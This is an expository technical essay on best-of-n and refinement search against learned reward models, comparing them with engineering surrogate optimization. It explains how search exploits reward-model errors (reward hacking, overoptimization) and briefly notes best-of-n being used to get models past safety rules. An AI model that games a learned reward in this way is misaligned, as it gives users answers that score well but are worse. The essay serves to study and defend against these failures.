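# How far inference-time search can push against a learned reward before exploiting its errors

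## Best-of-n, refinement and the errors of a learned reward

Inference-time search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A language model samples its output, so it usually gives two different answers when asked the same question twice, and one is often better than the other. Anyone who can tell which is better can have the model answer many times and keep the best attempt, or have it revise a single attempt repeatedly. Both methods use extra computation at inference, when the trained model is run.

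The hard part is telling which answer is better. People can do it, but they are slow and expensive, so developers train a second model to predict their judgments. This reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the learned reward r̂. The quality that r̂ should track is the true reward, r*. Measuring r* requires either careful human judgment or a kind of answer that someone can check. The two rewards agree often enough for search to help, but they don't agree everywhere, and the more candidates a search considers, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model has badly overrated.

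### From comparisons to a score

An annotator who produces training data for a reward model usually sees a prompt and two answers to it, and marks the better one. To turn a pile of such marks into a score, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. It ties the chance that one answer wins to the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

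Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the answers. If the two scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If y₁ scores 1 higher, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking it, and if it scores 3 higher, about 95%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which is to take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)) over all the labelled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

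The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a raw score has no meaning by itself. Lambert points out that the chosen answer was only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The formula also assumes that all annotators judge quality on the same scale. Annotators differ in expertise and values, and a survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward.

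For search, the most important limitation of a learned reward is the source of its comparisons. Annotators compared answers that a language model wrote under ordinary sampling. The training loss contains only those pairs, so it constrains the score only for the kinds of answers such a model usually writes. For unusual answers, the network extrapolates the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, good on the distribution that supplied the samples. Practitioners prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training or a close relative because, in Lambert's account, each model has its own patterns of writing and the data are more robust when the patterns match. But even perfectly matched data contain few rare answers. If the base model (the model that generates the candidates) gives a certain kind of answer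 once in ten thousand tries, that kind will hardly appear in the comparisons, but a search through ten thousand samples will more likely than not find one.

### Two procedures

Best-of-n, which some papers call reranking or rejection sampling, is the simplest search there is:

1. Draw n answers to the same prompt, independently, from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

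Best-of-n is crude but works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in WebGPT, the company's early system for answering questions by browsing the web, the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert (September 2026 edition) writes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query. Developers also run the same selection during training, drawing 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt and fine-tuning the model on the best ones. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions other uses, including work up to 2025 that trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n output, and attacks that use best-of-n to get a model past its safety rules.

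Iterative refinement works on one answer at a time:

1. Start with a single answer, the incumbent, and score it.
2. Ask the model for one or more revisions, showing it the incumbent and, usually, the evaluator's comments or some examples of what went wrong.
3. Score the revisions.
4. If the best revision outscores the incumbent, put it in the incumbent's place.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

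The refinement loop can also revise things other than answers to users' questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a growing class of systems built around this loop, with examples from 2023 to 2026: prompt optimizers that rewrite a model's instructions, agents that edit their own memories and tools, and searches that rewrite computer programs. The evaluator in these systems is often a small set of test tasks instead of a learned reward.

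Refinement can move further from the base model's usual answers than best-of-n can. Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the base model. Each round of refinement revises the previous round's answer, so twenty small changes in the same direction can produce an answer that the base model would almost never write on its own.

### How much search is n?

To compare amounts of search, researchers measure how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the base model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the base model and q(y) its probability after selection, then

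KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q(y) / p(y)), with y drawn from q.

The density ratio q(y)/p(y) is how many times likelier selection has made the answer y. The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when selection has changed nothing. OpenAI gives a special case in which one keeps sampling until an answer falls into some set of acceptable answers, then returns that answer. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the set's probability, so returning a random answer from the top 1% gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

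Best-of-n with n = 100 is nearly the same thing and slightly milder. The standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and it takes two lines to derive. Replace each answer's score by its rank u in the base model's distribution, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For ordinary samples u is uniform. For the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n). This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The same derivation shows that best-of-n never makes any answer more than n times likelier than it was.

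For years papers quoted the formula for best-of-n's divergence from the base model as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Equality holds when no two draws tie in score. Giving every distinct answer its own score is not enough, because the same answer can be drawn twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the exact condition, which is that the score distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. Text never exactly satisfies this condition, but Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most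 likely single answer. The formula is therefore nearly exact for a page of prose, where δ is tiny, but it can be far off for a yes-or-no question.

Best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly because the KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 adds 2.3 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) caution in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different kinds of search. A model can drift far in directions unrelated to quality, and a small change in the right direction can alter its behaviour a great deal.

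### Overstatement without decline

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the economic idea of the winner's curse to best-of-n. When every bidder in an auction estimates the value of the same item, the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated it most. Similarly, the top-scoring answer in best-of-n is chosen partly because it is good and partly because the learned reward overrates it.

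Suppose the true quality of the base model's answers follows a standard normal distribution, and the score equals true quality plus an independent standard normal error. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average, so the best of 100 scores is about √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Quality and error are independent and have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that score. The selected answer's true quality is therefore about 1.77 on average, which is half the improvement over the base model's mean that its score indicates.

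Even so, 1.77 is a real improvement. With n = 1,000, the average score rises to 4.58 and the true quality to 2.29. More search keeps raising true quality, though by less and less, and the gain is always half the gain in score. Gao and colleagues give the general result that, when quality and error are independent and normal, the expected true quality rises linearly with the score, with slope Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). A worse reward model makes this slope smaller but never negative.

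Hu and Tang measured the same overstatement in refinement loops. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, kept a rewrite if it did better on a selection set of test questions, and then tested the final instructions on 600 separate questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on the fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This error comes from sampling noise, so it shrinks as the number of selection questions grows. Scoring the same answer again with a reward model, however, normally returns the same score, including any error.

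Unlike best-of-n, a loop can also accumulate losses by accepting revisions that only appear to be improvements. Suppose every proposed revision makes the answer worse by an amount e, and the measurement error is normal with standard deviation e. About 16% of the revisions will look like improvements and be accepted. The error in an accepted revision's favor averages 1.53e, so the log shows an average gain of 0.53e even though the answer has become worse by e. If this is repeated with fresh test questions each round, quality steadily declines while the log shows only gains. The supposition is plausible, since only 4 to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's instrumented runs improved on the incumbent after the first round. They saw this kind of degradation in exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones, so the evidence for it is mixed so far.

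### Decline

Overstatement makes reported scores misleading, but decline is a more serious problem because further search lowers the true reward of the returned answer. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. The amount of search at which the true reward peaks is the turning point, which Khalaf and colleagues call the "hacking threshold". Independent normal errors cannot cause overoptimization in best-of-n. For it to occur, the errors must change in some way as the scores get higher.

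Answer length is a good example, which Gao and colleagues also use. Suppose longer answers are better across the range that annotators saw, and the reward model has learned that longer is always better. With invented numbers, let x be an answer's length, distributed as a standard normal among the base model's answers. The learned reward is x, and the true reward is x − 0.2x², which peaks at x = 2.5 and then falls. Only about one base answer in 160 is that long. On random pairs of answers, this reward model ranks 99.98% correctly. The table compares best-of-n using this reward model with the example with independent noise. All gains are over an average answer from the base model.

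| n | KL (nats) | Independent noise: score gain | Independent noise: true gain | Length error: score gain | Length error: true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 1.32 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.07 |

The noisy reward model is much less accurate than the nearly perfect one on ordinary answers, yet searching harder against it always helps. With the nearly perfect model, the true reward peaks near n = 100 and then falls. Accuracy on typical pairs, which developers usually check, is therefore a poor guide to how much search is safe against a reward model. The damage in the length example stays mild only because best-of-n lengthens answers so slowly as n grows. A refinement loop that made the answer a little longer each round would soon reach x = 5, where the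 true reward has fallen back to that of an average-length answer, and would then keep going. Best-of-n would need millions of samples to reach x = 5.

Both failures come under Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it by mechanism. In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. This is the winner's curse, which they regard as unavoidable because no measure is exact. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the measure is a simplification that fitted well enough where people observed it, like the straight line through a gently curved relation in the length example, or because the world itself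 works differently at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two more kinds of Goodhart effect. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, such as by lengthening answers because informative answers tend to be long. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that games the measure for its own ends. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. They observed the true reward rise and then fall, and attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

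Pure noise can also make the answers worse if very large errors are common enough that the error has a heavier tail than quality itself, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows. When the error has a thin tail, noise makes the scores too optimistic, but the answers get worse only if the learned relation breaks down.

### The engineer's advantage

Engineers meet this problem whenever testing every variant of a design is impractical. They run a slow simulation on a modest number of designs, fit a surrogate model to the results (a formula that approximates the simulation with less computation) and search the surrogate for the best design. The surrogate is most reliable near the designs it was fitted to, but its optimum tends to lie where it overestimates a design's quality, or outside the data altogether. Best-of-n works the same way, with the reward model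 as the surrogate and human judgment as the simulation.

When the surrogate recommends a design, however, the engineer can run the full simulation again to check the predicted performance, then refit the surrogate with the result before continuing the search. Ordinary best-of-n has no such step. The reward model scores n answers and the user gets the top one, but nobody checks whether any of the scores were right, including the winner's. Human labels cost so much that Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model as the ground truth in their experiments instead.

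During reinforcement learning, developers can pause to collect new comparisons on the model's current answers and fit a new reward model, which helps to correct the old one's errors. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by extending their fitted curves. If training covers a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final true reward is higher than with a single reward model by β·d·log k, where β is the coefficient of the decline in the fitted curve. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, and it cannot hold for very large k. Under that assumption, new comparisons counteract the extremal error but leave the regressional error unchanged. A search at inference can benefit in the same way only if true judgments are available while it is running. A good set of tests can provide them for a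 program in seconds, but they are usually unavailable for an essay that a user is waiting to read.

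## Trust regions in engineering design

In aerodynamics, engineers can check a surrogate's predictions, but each check takes a lot of computation. They estimate a shape's drag with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which numerically solves the equations of airflow around it. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, reports that one simulation of a delta wing takes about 450 hours on a single processor core. Testing a thousand wings this way would take the same core 51 years. The surrogate for this task takes a tenth of a second per wing on a graphics processor, so an optimizer can test a million wings in just over a day.

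Two of the benchmark's tasks show how wrong a surrogate can be at the point where an unrestricted search ends. Fazliani and colleagues ran several optimizers on a surrogate for the drag of a passenger car. All of them produced designs with very low predicted drag, but the cars were visibly unrealistic, with drooping rears. The benchmark includes no CFD for cars, so the evidence of error comes from the shapes and automated plausibility checks, not from recalculated drag. For airfoils (wing cross-sections), the surrogate's predictions could be checked directly. Its average error in drag is as low as 0.37% in ordinary smooth flow. But when the optimizers maximized the ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate was off by about 9% on the best design and by up to 18% on some designs along the way. Part of the difference arises because a ratio magnifies errors in its two terms, and the rest because the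 search moved to the edge of the range where the surrogate is reliable.

Trust-region methods are a compromise between searching the surrogate freely and simulating every candidate design. Alexandrov's *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* describes the latter as computationally prohibitive. The engineer optimizes the surrogate only in a neighbourhood of a design that the accurate simulation has already evaluated, then simulates the proposed design and uses the result to set the size of the next neighbourhood.

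### The algorithm

Engineers usually minimize a quantity such as drag or cost. The version below maximizes performance to match the rest of the discussion, which changes only the signs.

1. Start from a design x whose true performance f(x) is known, and choose a radius Δ.
2. Fit a local model m that approximates f near x.
3. Find the design within distance Δ of x that has the highest predicted performance. Call it x + s, where s is the step.
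4. Run the expensive simulation on that design to obtain f(x + s).
5. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one: ρ = (f(x + s) − f(x)) / (m(x + s) − m(x)).
6. If ρ is above a low threshold, move to x + s. Otherwise stay at x.
7. If ρ is above a high threshold, enlarge the radius. If it is below the low one, shrink the radius. In between, leave it alone. Return to step 2.

A ratio of 1 means the design improved exactly as much as the model predicted, and a negative ratio means it got worse. In the independent-noise example of the previous section, where the true gain was always half the gain in score, ρ would be 0.5.

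*A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, by Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, gives typical thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75. *A Trust-Region Framework for Optimization Using Hermite Kernel Surrogate Models*, by Ullmann, Ehring and colleagues (2025), gives 0.1 and 0.9, and typically halves or doubles the radius. The low threshold is lenient because a step that delivers only a fifth of the predicted gain is still an improvement, confirmed by the simulation, and there is no reason to discard it. Alexandrov and colleagues accept any step that improves f and use ρ only to set the radius. They shrink the radius when the model has overestimated the improvement by too much, but not when it has underestimated it.

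### Three iterations by hand

Let x be a single design variable, such as the angle of a flap, and let the true performance be f(x) = x − 0.2x². This is the curve from the answer-length example, which peaks at 1.25 when x = 2.5. Each simulation gives the performance and its slope, 1 − 0.4x, and the local model is the straight line with that value and slope. A sloping line has no peak, so without a radius the search would take an infinitely large step. The search starts at x = 0 with a radius of 1, uses thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75, and doubles or halves the radius.

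| Iteration | Current x | Radius | Model's slope | Proposed x | Predicted gain | Actual gain | ρ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | Accept, double the radius |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Accept, keep the radius |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.00 | Reject, halve the radius |

The model in the first iteration is the line m(x) = x, the same as the learned reward in the length example. It works well for a step of 1. The second step passes over the peak and delivers only a third of the predicted gain, but x = 3 is still better than x = 1. In the third iteration the slope correctly points back towards the peak, but a step of 2 goes much too far, to x = 1. The search has already simulated that design, so it doesn't need a new simulation to reject the step. The design stays at x = 3 and the radius falls to 1. The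 next proposal, x = 2, performs exactly as well as x = 3, which makes ρ zero, so the radius falls again, to 0.5. The fifth proposal is x = 2.5, the peak. The slope there is zero, so the search stops, having simulated five different designs.

### Why the search converges

The example worked because the line became more accurate as the radius shrank. The general form of this property is that the model is *fully linear*. In the definition that Li and Kannan (2026), in *Enhancing Model Based Derivative Free Optimization using Direct Search*, use, a model m is fully linear within radius Δ of x if there are constants κ_f and κ_g such that, for every step s no longer than Δ,

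|f(x + s) − m(x + s)| ≤ κ_f Δ²

‖∇f(x + s) − ∇m(x + s)‖ ≤ κ_g Δ

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes, one for each design variable. Halving the radius quarters the permitted error in value and halves the permitted error in slope. Convergence requires the same two constants to work for every model the search builds. In the worked example, the line's value is off by exactly 0.2s² and its slope by 0.4s, so κ_f = 0.2 and κ_g = 0.4 work everywhere.

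The value error shrinks with the square of the radius, but the improvement that the model predicts shrinks only in proportion to the radius, provided that the slope isn't zero. On a small enough region the error is therefore negligible compared with the predicted gain, and ρ must be close to 1. In the example, ρ = 1 − 0.2Δ/|slope| exactly, which reproduces all three ratios in the table. In general the model may be wrong by κ_f Δ² at each end of the step, and for small Δ the predicted gain is at least ½‖g‖Δ, where g is the model's gradient at x. Dividing one by the other gives

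|ρ − 1| ≤ 4κ_f Δ / ‖g‖

Suppose the search went on forever while the true slope stayed above some positive amount. Whenever the radius became small, ρ would be close to 1, so the search would accept the step and enlarge the radius. This would keep the radius above some fixed minimum. Each of the infinitely many accepted steps would then raise the true performance by at least a fixed amount, so performance would grow without limit. No real design has unlimited performance, so the slope must approach zero, its value at a stationary point. Li and Kannan prove this convergence for a method that alternates between a trust region and another kind of search. They assume that the true gradient changes smoothly, that the models' curvature is bounded, and that each step achieves a minimum share of the gain available in the steepest direction.

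In practice nobody knows κ_f, so an engineer can't calculate a safe radius in advance. The ratio test removes the need to calculate one, because it shrinks the region until the model's predictions are accurate enough. But shrinking only helps if the model becomes more accurate as the region gets smaller. If a surrogate had the wrong slope at x, its predictions could fail at every radius, and the search would stop at a design that could still be improved.

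When the simulation supplies gradients, a model with the right value and slope at x is easy to build. Otherwise the engineer has to infer the slopes from simulations at nearby points, which must be well spread. Points along a single line, for example, can't be used to estimate how performance changes away from that line. So when a step does badly and the points are poorly placed, the algorithm in Li and Kannan keeps the radius and repairs the model first. A full quadratic model in n variables needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 points, while one without interactions between variables needs 2n + 1 (Hameed, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Trust-region Filter Algorithms utilising Hessian Information for Grey-Box Optimisation*). With twelve variables, the full model needs 91 simulations and the simpler one needs 25.

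### Local peaks, noise and cost

A stationary point may not be the best design. If the curve in the example had a second, higher peak at x = 10, the search would still have stopped at 2.5, where every small change makes the design worse. Li and Kannan warn that trust-region methods often end at poor local optima, especially when the initial region is badly sized. When their method fails to make progress, it switches to testing a pattern of points around the current design without using a model. Other methods fit a surrogate to the whole design space and choose each new simulation by a criterion such as expected improvement.

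The guarantee also assumes that the true evaluation is exact. Kurt, Bük and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology*, reshaped an airfoil to have a good lift-to-drag ratio at the worst combination of speed and angle within a given range. To evaluate each shape, they had to find its worst combination, but they could search only approximately, which introduced random error. They point out that the model's error therefore does not go to zero as the region shrinks. The ratio test has the same problem. With a slope of 0.2 and a radius of 0.05, the predicted gain is only 0.01, so noise of 0.02 in each evaluation would often determine the sign of ρ. At that point, shrinking the radius makes the test less informative.

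Finally, the proof puts no limit on how many simulations the search will take, and a method with a proof of convergence can need more of them than one without. Hameed and colleagues compared a classical trust-region method, for which earlier work had proved convergence, with variants that also adjust the shape of the region to the curvature of the problem. On 25 test problems, the classical method solved 92% and needed up to 2,194 iterations. With a suitable surrogate, the variants solved all 25 within 116 iterations. In the design of a pressure vessel, they cut the number of computationally demanding evaluations roughly tenfold. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge that the faster variants don't strictly satisfy the classical conditions for convergence, and recommend treating them as practical heuristics.

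### The 1998 framework

Trust regions began in numerical mathematics, where the local model was almost always a quadratic formula. Engineers had better approximations, such as simulations with simplified physics, which could remain accurate over a much larger neighbourhood. To avoid following these too far, they capped each change to a design with "move limits" set by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues knew of no convergence proof for methods with move limits. They also observed that earlier analysis in structural optimization had mostly concerned whether a search would solve the approximate problem, with little attention to whether it would solve the original one.

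Their framework, published in 1998, lets an engineer use almost any approximation a(x) inside the trust-region algorithm. The main requirements are that a(x) match the true simulation in both value and gradient at the current design. If the curvature of a(x) is also bounded, convergence follows from nearly the same argument as for quadratic models.

A fast simulation will rarely meet these requirements by itself, but the engineer can correct it. Alexandrov and colleagues describe one method, which uses the ratio of the accurate simulation f to the fast simulation f_lo, β(x) = f(x)/f_lo(x). If the accurate simulation gives 10 and the fast one gives 8, then β is 1.25 at that design. The engineer also calculates the slope of β there, uses it to build a linear approximation of β, and multiplies the fast simulation by that approximation. The corrected model exactly matches the accurate simulation's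 value and gradient at the current design, and elsewhere it keeps the physics that the fast simulation captures.

When a proposed design disappoints, a trust-region method repeats the optimization within a smaller radius rather than moving part of the way back towards the old design. Alexandrov and colleagues explain why moving part of the way back can fail. An optimizer running on the surrogate may go from design A to B and then turn towards C. The surrogate's slope is sure to match the true slope only at A, so the straight line from A to C may start in a direction that makes the design worse, in which case a shorter step along that line would not help. Repeating the optimization within a smaller radius can change the step's direction as well as its length.

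Unlike the classical method, the framework also lets the engineer change the approximation. When ρ is low, the engineer can either shrink the region or switch to a more accurate approximation. When ρ is high, one that takes less computation may be good enough. Alexandrov and colleagues only suggest this second use of the ratio and leave its practical value to future work. The paper contains no experiments and covers only unconstrained problems.

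### Heating a building with fewer simulations

Ullmann and colleagues tested a recent descendant of this method on heating one floor of a building. The aim is to adjust twelve parameters for the heaters, doors and walls to keep one room at 18 degrees at the lowest cost when it is 5 degrees outside. Each true evaluation requires solving the heat-flow equation with 80,601 unknowns. The surrogate matches the true cost and its gradient at the designs the search has already visited as well as at the current one.

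Ullmann and colleagues have a formula that bounds the error of their type of surrogate at any design. Their trust region consists of all designs where this bound, divided by the predicted cost, is below a limit. Unlike a ball around the current design, this region can extend further in directions where the search has already collected data. The algorithm also uses the bound to reject a proposed design without simulating it if the design would miss the required improvement even with the most favourable error that the bound allows. It still simulates every design it accepts, because the next surrogate has to match the simulation at that design.

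From five random starting points, the method needed 43.4 simulations on average, compared with 54.2 for a standard optimizer working directly on the simulation and 75.0 for a trust-region method with ordinary quadratic models. All three finished within 0.1% of the best known objective value on average. The method therefore needed about 20% fewer simulations than the standard optimizer, but this probably overstates its advantage. The 43.4 figure comes from the best of three surrogate settings (the worst averaged 52.8), and it excludes the simulations that Ullmann and colleagues ran beforehand to estimate a constant in the error bound. Their estimate can approach the true constant only from below, so the bound may be too small and the trust region too large. On an easier problem with two parameters, the difference almost disappeared, with 6.8 simulations against 7.0.

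### What the guarantee needs

To get the same guarantee for another kind of search, one would first need a way to measure how near a candidate is to the current one. The heating example shows that a valid bound on the surrogate's error can replace ordinary distance. For two pieces of text, neither a distance nor such a bound is obvious. KL divergence doesn't help here because it compares whole distributions rather than single answers.

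The surrogate's error must also fall faster than its predicted gain as the region shrinks. Engineers achieve this by refitting the surrogate to true values at or near each new design. A reward model normally stays fixed during a search, and it need not match the true reward at the current answer. Restricting the search to small revisions of that answer may keep it among answers like those the reward model was trained on, but this doesn't make the predicted improvements correct.

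Above all, the search needs a true evaluation of the designs it proposes, or at least a valid error bound that makes one unnecessary. The actual improvement is the numerator of ρ, and without it the search can't distinguish a safe radius from one that is far too large.

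## Infill criteria and error estimates in engineering design

A trust-region search can end at a local peak. To avoid this, engineers fit one surrogate to the whole design space and then choose designs to simulate one at a time. The rule for choosing each design is called an infill criterion. The simplest rule is to simulate the design with the highest predicted performance, but this often leads to a false peak. Better rules also account for how wrong the surrogate may be at each design, so they need a surrogate that provides an error estimate.

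### A prediction with a standard error

The usual choice is a Gaussian process. Engineers call the method kriging, after Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer who estimated the grade of gold ore from scattered samples. For any design x, the model returns a predicted performance ŷ(x) and a standard error s(x). Both follow from the assumption that similar designs perform similarly. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, express this as a correlation between the performances of two designs x and x′:

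correlation = exp(−Σ θ_h |x_h − x′_h|^p_h)

The sum is over the design variables. A large θ_h means performance changes quickly with variable h, so even a nearby design is weak evidence about a new one. The exponent p_h lies between 1 and 2 and is higher for smoother functions. Engineers estimate these parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the existing simulation results most probable.

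Let y be the list of simulated performances, R the matrix of correlations among the simulated designs, and r the list of correlations between those designs and x. Let μ be the mean performance, σ the standard deviation around it, and **1** a column of ones. Then

ŷ(x) = μ + rᵀR⁻¹(y − **1**μ)

s²(x) = σ² [1 − rᵀR⁻¹r + (1 − **1**ᵀR⁻¹r)² / (**1**ᵀR⁻¹**1**)]

The last term accounts for μ being an estimate. If μ is known and only one design has been simulated, the formulas reduce to ŷ = μ + r(y − μ) and s = σ√(1 − r²). Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the simulated design scored 2. A design whose correlation with it is 0.9 has a predicted performance of 1.8 and a standard error of 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, the prediction is 1.0 and the standard error is 0.87. An uncorrelated design has a prediction of 0, the mean, and a standard error of 1. The standard error is zero at the simulated design itself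 because rerunning the deterministic simulation would give the same result.

Other surrogates need a substitute for s. *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (Neufang, Pajak and colleagues, 2024) describes ENTMOOT, an optimizer that predicts with decision trees and measures uncertainty as the distance from a design to the nearest one already tested.

### Stalling at a false peak

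Forrester and Keane (2009), in *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization*, show that a search that ignores the standard error can miss the global minimum. They minimized the function (6x − 2)² sin(12x − 4) for x between 0 and 1. Its lowest value is −6.02, near x = 0.76, but it also has a shallow dip to −0.99 near x = 0.14. Starting from three evaluations, they made five more, each at the surrogate's predicted minimum, and refitted the surrogate after each one. The search settled in the shallow dip, where each new evaluation made the surrogate more accurate but gave almost no information about the rest of the range.

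*A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) points out that the search can even stop at a design that isn't a local optimum. If the engineer has already simulated the surrogate's best design, simulating it again adds no information, even though the true function may still slope at that point. An exact match is unlikely, but many searches stop when the predicted optimum is close enough to an earlier design. Matching the surrogate's slope to the true one, as trust-region methods do, prevents this failure but doesn't help find a higher peak elsewhere.

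Always simulating the design with the largest standard error would be no better, because the search would spread its simulations evenly over the design space, including regions where every design is poor. A useful criterion has to combine the prediction ŷ with its standard error s.

### Three infill criteria

The formulas below are for maximization, and f_best is the best performance simulated so far. Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions.

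- **Probability of improvement** is the chance that a design will reach a target T, which is usually above f_best: PI = Φ((ŷ − T)/s).
- **Expected improvement** is the average amount by which the design will beat f_best, counting zero when it doesn't: EI = (ŷ − f_best)Φ(u) + sφ(u), where u = (ŷ − f_best)/s.
- **The optimistic confidence bound** is the prediction plus a number κ of standard errors: ŷ + κs.

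Suppose the best simulated design scored 10. Candidate A has a predicted performance of 10.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and candidate B has 9.5 with a standard error of 2. For A, u is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.22. For B, u is −0.25 and the expected improvement is −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 = 0.57. The engineer should therefore simulate B.

| Criterion | A | B | Next simulation |
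|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted performance | 10.2 | 9.5 | A |
| Probability of reaching 10 | 84% | 40% | A |
| Probability of reaching 11 | 0.003% | 23% | B |
| Expected improvement | 0.22 | 0.57 | B |
| Optimistic bound, κ = 1 | 10.4 | 11.5 | B |

A will probably be slightly better than the current best. B will probably be worse, but it may be much better. If it is worse, the engineer keeps the design that scored 10 and loses only the time spent on one simulation.

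Which design the probability of improvement favours depends on the target. Jones tested this on a function with a deceptive first peak. With a target 25% better than the surrogate's optimum, the search found the region of the global optimum within 11 iterations. With a target only 1% better, it was still searching close to the first peak. Jones recommends trying 27 targets at once, grouping the resulting designs into clusters and simulating one from each cluster. The optimistic bound similarly depends on the choice of κ, and Jones proves that trying every possible κ leads to the same search as trying every possible target. Expected improvement is appealing partly because it needs no target.

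### Bonus or penalty

Expected improvement always rises with the standard error s, because its derivative with respect to s is φ(u), which Jones and colleagues show is positive. The optimistic bound also includes a bonus for uncertainty whenever κ is positive. The bonus is justified because the engineer plans to simulate the chosen design and can discard it if it performs poorly. Forrester and Keane insist that the optimum at any stage is the best result of the true function, not the surrogate's best prediction.

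The direction of this adjustment is easy to misread from the notation. Most engineering papers minimize the objective, so Neufang and colleagues write the optimistic bound as ŷ − κs and minimize it. Subtracting κs makes uncertain designs more attractive when minimizing but less attractive when maximizing.

Suppose the engineer has to build A or B without simulating it first. A would be better than the existing design by 0.2 on average. B would be worse by 0.5 on average, with about a one in ten chance of scoring below 7. The engineer couldn't discard a bad result, so the bonus has no justification. Best-of-n is in the same position, because it returns its chosen answer without measuring the true reward.

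If predictions are correct on average at every level of uncertainty, and only average performance matters, the engineer should choose the highest prediction and ignore s, applying neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty. But a raw score doesn't meet the first condition. In the earlier example with independent noise, if the error has standard deviation e instead of 1, the expected quality is the score divided by 1 + e². An answer that scores 3 with e = 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.4, while one that scores 4 with e = 2 has an expected quality of only 0.8, so the answer with the lower score is the better choice.

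Kriging automatically corrects its predictions far from the data by returning them to the mean. The Bradley–Terry loss has no term that does this for a reward model's score on an unusual answer. A pessimistic score can add a correction afterwards. In a maximization problem, this score is ŷ − κs, where ŷ is the predicted value, s is its estimated standard error, and κ sets the size of the penalty.

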